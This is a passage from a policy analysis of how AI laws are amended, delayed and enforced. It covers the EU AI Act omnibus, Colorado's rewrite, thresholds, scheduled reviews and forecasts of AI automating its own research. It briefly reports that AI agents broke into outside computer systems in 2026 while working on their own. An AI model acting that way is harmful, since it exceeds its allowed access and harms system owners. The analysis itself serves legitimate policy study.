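Legal limits on weakening a law worked, but only against the institution they applied to. California's one-way clause restricts the legislature, whose amendments since 2020 have mostly widened the privacy law. The clause did not stop the state's privacy agency from cutting back its own draft rules on automated decisions. The AI Act similarly restricts what the Commission can take off the high-risk list, but it could not stop Parliament and the Council from postponing the duties for every use on that list.

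The 2026 amendment both delayed rules and added the ban on sexual images, partly because of how it began. It belonged to one of ten "omnibus" packages that the Commission has proposed since February 2025 to simplify EU law, according to a Council statement carried in *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The packages gave companies the delay they had asked for and members of Parliament a bill to which they could attach the ban. By the final vote, nobody could reject the delay without also rejecting the ban, so supporters of stricter rules had to accept the delay to get a ban they might otherwise have waited years for.

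Legislatures also postpone rules when negotiations over their content fail. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that Colorado's 2025 special session could agree only to move the date. People who disagree about what a duty should be can often agree to delay it. A legislature that reopens a law shortly before its application date is therefore likely to postpone it, whatever the sponsors intended.

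### How fast each route was

The next table shows how many months the fastest and slowest completed examples from the cases took. For courts, it also includes *Van Buren*, an American anti-hacking case. For legislation, the count runs from the bill's introduction or the Commission's proposal until the new duty applied. For delegated rules and codes, it starts with the law that authorised them. For regulators, it starts with the product's release or a complaint. For courts, it starts with the complaint in *Google Spain* and the passage of the law in *Van Buren*.

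| Route | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Under 12, California's protection of brain data | 76, the GDPR |
| Delegated rules | 26, California's first privacy regulations | Over 130, US registration of dealers in single-security swaps |
| Codes of practice | 17, Ofcom's codes on illegal content | 21, Ofcom's codes on children |
| Interpretation by regulators | 4, Italy's order on ChatGPT | 55, Ireland's decision on Facebook's advertising |
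| Interpretation by courts | About 50, *Google Spain* | Over 360, *Van Buren* |

Writing rules under delegated power was slower than its reputation suggests. It also begins only after the legislature has finished, so a law that needs detailed rules takes the time of both steps. Colorado's attorney general has less than eight months to write rules under the 2026 law, which would be the fastest example here if they arrive on time. The quickest statutes were narrow. California added one type of data to a list, and the EU added its ban on sexual images to a bill already in progress, which was finished just over 12 months after the Commission proposed it.

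Legislators can also loosen a law faster than they can tighten it, because nobody needs time to prepare for a duty that no longer applies. The AI Act amendment's postponement took effect three days after the EU published the text on 24 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, but its new ban did not apply until December.

British ministers' new power over chatbots was meant to let them act quickly, but it reduces Parliament's scrutiny of what could be large changes. Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* reports Lorna Woods's estimate that the changes amount to adding another third to the Online Safety Act. A delegated power can also go unused, as the AI Act's power over the high-risk list has. Parliament tried to prevent that in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, also passed in 2026,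 which gives ministers related powers. Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* explains that ministers must present the first regulations within 12 months of a progress statement. If they miss that deadline, they must explain why and present the regulations six months later.

Interpreting existing rules was the quickest route when a regulator was willing to commit to a reading, but doing so brings legal risk. Italy acted on ChatGPT within four months, but a court later overturned its fine. The European Commission has been more careful. Under its reading of the AI Act, it matters which models are already on sale in the EU, yet in September 2026 it declined to say which versions were available there, according to Cornelißen.

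### Other explanations for slow enforcement

The GDPR is the best test of whether a law's scope explains slow enforcement, because every national authority applied the same text. Complaints that one group filed on the same day led to a fine after eight months in France and after more than four and a half years in Ireland. Part of the difference came from the one-stop-shop procedure, which France avoided in the Google case, and part from the Irish authority's own reading of the law.

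Staff shortages plausibly explain the AI Act's enforcement problems. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit a few days before its powers began. A unit that small can send letters but will struggle to inspect several advanced models at once. Staffing doesn't explain every case, though. Ofcom hired far more people for online safety, and its first main duties still took 17 months to start. AIG already had a federal supervisor, which did not stop the swaps.

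Much of the wait before a duty begins is due to late standards and guidance. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission's guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk were still drafts in July 2026, five months after their deadline. Its guidelines on transparency were drafts too, yet most of the transparency duties began on schedule that August. Without final guidance, a chatbot's maker can still work out how to tell users that they are talking to software, but a medical device's maker cannot so easily decide how accurate the law requires the device to be. Legislators could have started the simpler high-risk duties, such as keeping records, on time and postponed only those that depended on a standard.

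Court challenges undid enforcement more often than they delayed it. A court froze California's new privacy regulations for only about seven months, while Amazon and OpenAI had large fines overturned years after regulators began investigating them. Colorado is the exception. Alston & Bird (2026) attributes the attorney general's promise to hold off enforcing the 2024 law to xAI's lawsuit. So even if the legislature had not reopened the law, companies would probably have faced no enforcement in June 2026, and some of the delay that critics blame on the reopening would have happened anyway.

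Regulators also chose to be patient. Mätzler, who represents AI companies, describes the AI Office's supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. The office sent its first formal requests three weeks after it gained the power to fine, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Its approach changed when its powers began, although the rules for the models it supervises had stayed the same. Legislators had set the start date for those powers in 2024 and kept it when they postponed the high-risk duties.

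## How each strategy performs when AI capabilities change quickly

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models 63 months later, in August 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT about 19 months into that period, and AI agents came into wide use later. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act suits agents badly. The Act's drafters assumed that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each company involved has a clear role. Neither assumption holds well for agents, which can plan, use other software and change course during a task.

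When AI capabilities change quickly, whether it is better to enforce a law as it stands or amend it depends on how fast the risks it doesn't cover grow and how long an amendment takes.

### How fast capabilities grew in 2025 and 2026

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design AI research experiments and interpret the results. The model under test proposed each experiment, and the same second model always wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn divided the same eight tasks among 24 human experts, kept the best human attempt on each, and compared how much computing time people and models needed to reach the same score.

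The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

In the same study, performance grew much more slowly when measured only by the quality of the final answer, ignoring computing time. It doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no acceleration. Between two yearly reviews of a law, a measure growing at the faster rate increases sixteenfold, while one growing at the slower rate does not quite double.

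The other measure, which is closer to ordinary work, is the share of research tasks that AI agents complete without help. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

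Neither figure measures harm. The ability to do long technical tasks without help is relevant, because the agents that got into outside computer systems in 2026 were doing such tasks on their own. But nobody has shown that harm grows at the same rate as test scores.

### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how the pieces fit together. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for AI.

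Suppose the activities a law covers would cause $10 million of harm a month without it, and the law's requirements prevent half of that harm. If legislators reopen the law and suspend those requirements for 16 months, the length of the EU's delay for the listed high-risk uses, the suspension would allow $80 million of harm that the law would have prevented.

Meanwhile, a new harm appears outside the law's scope. The monthly harm starts at zero and grows by g units each month, so it equals g × t in month t. An amendment covering it takes effect after L = 24 months, and legislators replace the whole law after T = 60 months. If the new duties also prevent half the harm (e = 0.5), the amendment prevents e × g × (T² − L²) / 2 units of harm before the law is replaced.

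For example, at g = 0.5, the new harm adds up to 900 units over 60 months. Of these, 144 occur before the amendment starts working, and it prevents half of the remaining 756, or 378.

| Case | g | L | D | Cost of delay | Gain from amendment | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing new harm | 0.5 | 24 | 16 | 80 | 378 | +298 |
| Slow-growing new harm | 0.05 | 24 | 16 | 80 | 38 | −42 |
| Break-even | 0.106 | 24 | 16 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
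| Fast-growing harm, slow amendment | 0.5 | 54 | 16 | 80 | 86 | +6 |
| Slow-growing harm, no suspension | 0.05 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 38 | +38 |

In the first case, reopening the law is worthwhile even though it suspends protection for 16 months, because by the end of the period the new harm is three times as large as the old one. In the second, the new harm reaches only 3 units a month, so the legislature does better to enforce the law as it stands.

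The break-even rate is 2 × H × D / (T² − L²). At a break-even rate of 0.106, the new harm grows to a little over 6 units a month after five years, compared with the 10 units the law already covers. A new risk can therefore justify reopening the law even while it causes less harm than the risks already covered.

Slow legislation changes the result most. If the amendment takes 54 months, which is less time than the AI Act's first enforcement powers over models took, the gain in the fast case falls from 378 to about 86, barely more than the loss from delay. The break-even rate rises to about 0.47. Rapid technical change, often given as the reason to reopen a law, favours an amendment only if it arrives while most of the harm is still to come.

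If amending the rules suspends nothing, the delay has no downside, and even the slow-growing harm is worth covering. Britain's extension of the Online Safety Act to chatbots, which suspends nothing, is close to this case.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that old and new duties work equally well, so e drops out of the break-even rate. In practice they differ. When the EU postponed its high-risk duties, the technical standards were unfinished and many governments had not appointed anyone to enforce the duties. If the postponed duties would have prevented only a fifth of the harm, the delay adds 32 units of harm instead of 80, and the break-even rate falls to about 0.04. New duties can also be the less effective ones, especially if a regulator has never enforced anything like them.

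A delay can also cause a greater loss than expected from its official length. Hospitals that had slowed their preparations for new billing codes did not restart at once when the new date approached, and Pakistani taxpayers learned to expect extensions. If the suspension effectively lasts 24 months, the loss is 120 units.

The model also assumes that the amendment will cover the new harm, as its supporters intend. If the chance of that is only one in three, the expected gain in the fast case falls to 126 units. The amendment could instead narrow the law, as Colorado's did, and the gain may then be negative.

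Steady growth is probably the most doubtful assumption. Suppose instead that the new harm starts at 0.5 units a month and doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles every 24 months, the amendment gains about 32 units, less than the loss from the delay. If it doubles every 12 months, the gain is about 121 units. If it doubles every six months, the gain is more than 2,000, though by then the new harm would be about 50 times the old one, and someone would surely have acted. The decision depends on a growth rate that legislators can't observe when they have to choose.

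The sums also leave out the cost of complying, the benefits of the technology and anything that happens after month 60. They are calculated as if later protection could make up for any harm.

### Open-ended duties and codes

In the model, when an open-ended duty already covers a new risk, L is small and there is no D. But regulators still need a way to tell whether a company has met the duty, and this is harder when AI capabilities change quickly.

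Gardhouse and colleagues use a vending machine as an example. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small one in its office, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and once offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Some months later, better models and a second agent acting as chief executive improved the results in Anthropic's office, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console.

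The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, consistent and robust. Accuracy is hard to define for an AI shopkeeper, which could answer every question correctly and still go bankrupt. Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness comes closest to fitting an agent but is difficult to achieve in one. Even a duty that prescribes no fixed steps can become outdated if it assumes an older kind of product.

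Codes of practice can fill some of these gaps without a change in the law. Gardhouse and colleagues find that relatively little in the Act addresses deliberate misuse of agents, while the code for general-purpose models requires extensive measures against misuse and strong cybersecurity. But providers have wide discretion in how they implement the code, and companies help to write technical standards, so the limits on agents may be weaker than legislators intended. Codes can also be slow to produce, as Ofcom's first ones were.

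Somebody also has to test the models. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, typically needs at least one to two weeks to test a model on its main set of tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It also skips some releases for lack of capacity. Legislation takes much longer than a few weeks, but a regulator with a few dozen evaluators would face the same limits as METR with less experience. Kolt and colleagues suggest that manual oversight may not work at this scale and that automated oversight may become necessary, despite its own risks.

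### Thresholds

A compute threshold is attractive because a company can calculate in advance whether it applies. It goes out of date in two directions.

If legislators leave a compute threshold unchanged, it covers more and more models. At the pace training compute grew up to 2024, models would reach California's threshold, ten times the EU's, only about a year and a half after reaching the EU's. If the threshold is raised to follow the most advanced models, cheaper models outside the rules will acquire abilities that once worried legislators, and those abilities are no less dangerous because better models exist. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that researchers at Epoch AI had an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

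A threshold based on training compute also leaves out a growing share of what makes models capable, including the computing power they use when they run. Kolt and colleagues note that reasoning models gained new abilities when developers gave them more of it.

Legislators could set a threshold on ability instead. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It measures difficulty rather than how long the model works, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

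The measure also has problems as a legal trigger. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most real work. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. If a law written that January had set a threshold of 24 hours, METR's test could not have reliably shown four months later which models had crossed it.

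Statisticians disagree less about the trend in AI time horizons than about their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, added uncertainty about human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That much error is tolerable in a chart, but a company just over a legal limit would challenge the measurement in court. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so raising a legal threshold tenfold would not always represent the same increase in ability.

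METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". A capability threshold probably works better as a reason for a regulator to examine a model, with the regulator free to change the test, than as the boundary for criminal or financial penalties.

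### Delegated lists

If an agency can add to a list, it doesn't have to wait for legislators, though most of the delegated rules in the earlier cases took more than two years. A list of uses also works less well for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the AI Act but are not necessarily high-risk, because that depends largely on the intended use. An agent sold for general office work can sort both job applications and customer complaints. The customer chooses the use after the sale, so adding entries to the list may not settle who has which duties.

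The AI Act also lacks the trigger for change that Kolt and colleagues looked for, so the easiest decision each year is to leave the high-risk list unchanged, as the Commission did in 2026.

### Scheduled reviews

Americans have been promising to review old rules since at least 1946, and the record is poor. In McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, a survey mainly of federal environmental, health and safety regulation, the researchers collected 32 initiatives to revise existing rules and looked for what they called planned adaptation. To qualify, a programme needed a prior commitment to reconsider its policy and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that reconsideration. Five did:

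- the Environmental Protection Agency's health standards for common air pollutants
- aircraft safety, where an independent board investigates accidents
- the Food and Drug Administration's monitoring of drugs after approval
- recommended nutrient levels for people
- nutrient requirements for animals

Over half of the 32 programmes failed because the researchers could not confirm that they had happened or had changed anything substantial. Six were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers found no evidence that any of these reviews had started. Other programmes changed rules without gathering evidence. The highway safety agency published many studies of its old rules, but its staff knew of no rule that had changed as a result. The survey was exploratory and the researchers expected more programmes to turn up, so five in 32 is not the success rate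 of reviews in general. The results do suggest that a review date achieves little on its own.

Air pollution regulation is the best of the five cases. Congress required a scientific review of each standard every five years. Outside scientists check the evidence before policy officials decide whether to change the standard, and some reviews have led to looser limits. For particulate matter, Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to prepare for the reviews. Regulators began by controlling visible smoke, then moved to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5, as studies showed that the smallest particles did the most damage. McCray and colleagues doubt that these changes would have happened as quickly without the scheduled reviews.

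Even so, the agency missed the five-year deadline, and several reviews began only after lawsuits and court orders. The nutrition programmes lost steady funding and now revise their figures only when they can find sponsors. A programme that struggles to review soot limits every five years would not manage to review AI rules every six months.

Aviation has a system that copes better with rapid change. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps investigators ready and sends them to every civil aviation accident when it happens, rather than waiting for a scheduled date. It then publishes recommendations, and the authorities have carried out more than 80% of them. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in 1975, after a dispute over cargo doors that had failed on DC-10 aircraft. A similar body for AI could have examined the 2026 intrusions within weeks. But it would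 need companies to obey reporting duties, because a break-in by an AI agent is easier to hide than a plane crash and may be known only to the agent's developer. OpenAI had not filed the report that the AI Act required about one of those intrusions.

In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who change the rule. Outsiders, usually Congress, imposed these arrangements because no agency had pushed for them enthusiastically. Officials explained this reluctance by saying that a rule is harder to enforce if it may soon be relaxed, that changing course looks weak, and that there is little money for reopening old questions. These reasons resemble the case for fixing a law's scope. McCray and colleagues also speculate that companies prefer a bad rule to a changing one and that public-interest groups fear losing if they have to fight over the same rule repeatedly.

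One argument for scheduled review is that researchers and funders have no reason to find out whether a rule works if everyone regards it as permanent. This matters for AI because much of the evidence belongs to the companies. A known review date gives regulators a reason to ask for it.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date, or sunset clause, is stricter than a review because the law lapses unless legislators renew it. This prevents a law from staying in force through inertia, but it also means that existing duties end by default. In the model, a 16-month lapse while legislators argue causes the same 80-unit loss as a deliberate suspension.

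Legislators often renew laws with expiry dates without resolving the argument behind them. The EU's temporary exception for scanning private messages for images of child abuse was due to end in August 2024, but legislators extended it to April 2026 because they had not agreed on a permanent law. Sometimes renewal fails, as it did in March 2020, when three American surveillance powers expired because the House and Senate could not agree on one text. An AI law with an expiry date would give companies the same incentive to wait as an expected postponement.

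Expiry dates work better on exemptions. If Congress had excluded swaps from regulation for only five years in 2000, it would have had to vote again in 2005 to keep the exclusion, when the market in credit default swaps had grown severalfold. If legislators could not agree, regulators would have regained their powers. Congress would have needed a separate provision to keep the swaps from becoming void, which it knew how to write. A legislature unsure whether to regulate AI research or small developers could exempt them for a fixed period and leave everyone else's duties in place.

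### Irreversible harm and mistaken rules

The risk of irreversible harm can justify an early rule even when the harm is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that a new ability has a 2% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 5,000 units, and that an early rule would halve that chance. The rule's expected benefit is 50 units, even though there is a 98% chance that it has nothing to prevent. If it costs 20 units a year, legislators could justify keeping it for two and a half years while they learn more. If they could never repeal it, it would cost 200 units over ten years for the same benefit of 50.

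The case for early coverage is strongest where harm is permanent and the rule is easy to remove. Legislators can usually loosen a law faster than they can tighten it, which favours acting early. According to Kolt and colleagues, AI that connects to many other systems, such as a widely used stock-trading tool, spreads risk further than AI that runs in a closed setting. Early rules could cover the connected systems first.

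There is also a good argument for waiting, because experts have misjudged the pace of AI progress in both directions. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model measured at that point had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, a model released two and a half months after that one was estimated at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative, while noting that the newer model's horizon could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had erred the other way in its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario described, a figure the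 group later raised to about 75%.

A detailed rule based on either forecast would have been wrong within a year. Mistaken forecasts are a reason to keep precise predictions out of statutes, but not necessarily a reason to do nothing. The first American limits on airborne particles covered the wrong size, but they gave regulators a rule they could correct.

### If AI automates its own research

Forecasts about AI that does AI research matter most for this choice. If models improve their successors, capabilities could grow faster than any trend from 2025 suggests, and much of the work would happen inside companies, using models they don't sell.

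In October 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and observed no bottleneck that would stop it increasing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check how well the evidence supports them.

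The estimated speed-up led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts substantially. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group's members now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Because the model had assigned it such a low probability, there is good reason to take the evidence seriously but also reason to doubt the model.

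*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues against such forecasts using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, public benchmarks implied task lengths 33 times those OpenAI recorded for the same models and 41 times those Google recorded. Naam says the gap is widening and complains that Anthropic has not released comparable data. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) supports part of this argument. It reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, which is not possible when choosing a research direction.

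Naam's figures are strong evidence that AI will not soon replace researchers and work unsupervised, but weaker evidence on whether it speeds them up. A company can move twice as fast with agents that often fail if people catch the failures easily. In its earlier *Research acceleration* report, from September, OpenAI said that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

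Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). A doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still appear later. It therefore remains unclear whether a legislature would have months or years to act between the automation of research and the arrival of much more capable systems.

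A bill introduced in January 2027 would start to bind companies in 2033 if it took as long as the GDPR. If it moved as fast as the AI Omnibus, it would be in force by September 2027. If the shorter forecasts are right, an ordinary amendment would come after the changes it was meant to address, and legislators would have to depend mostly on existing powers, including the AI Office's right to demand information and California's reporting requirements on the internal use of models. They could still pass a short amendment, provided it left those powers in place. If Naam is right, a short amendment would do little harm, and there would be time to write a better one.
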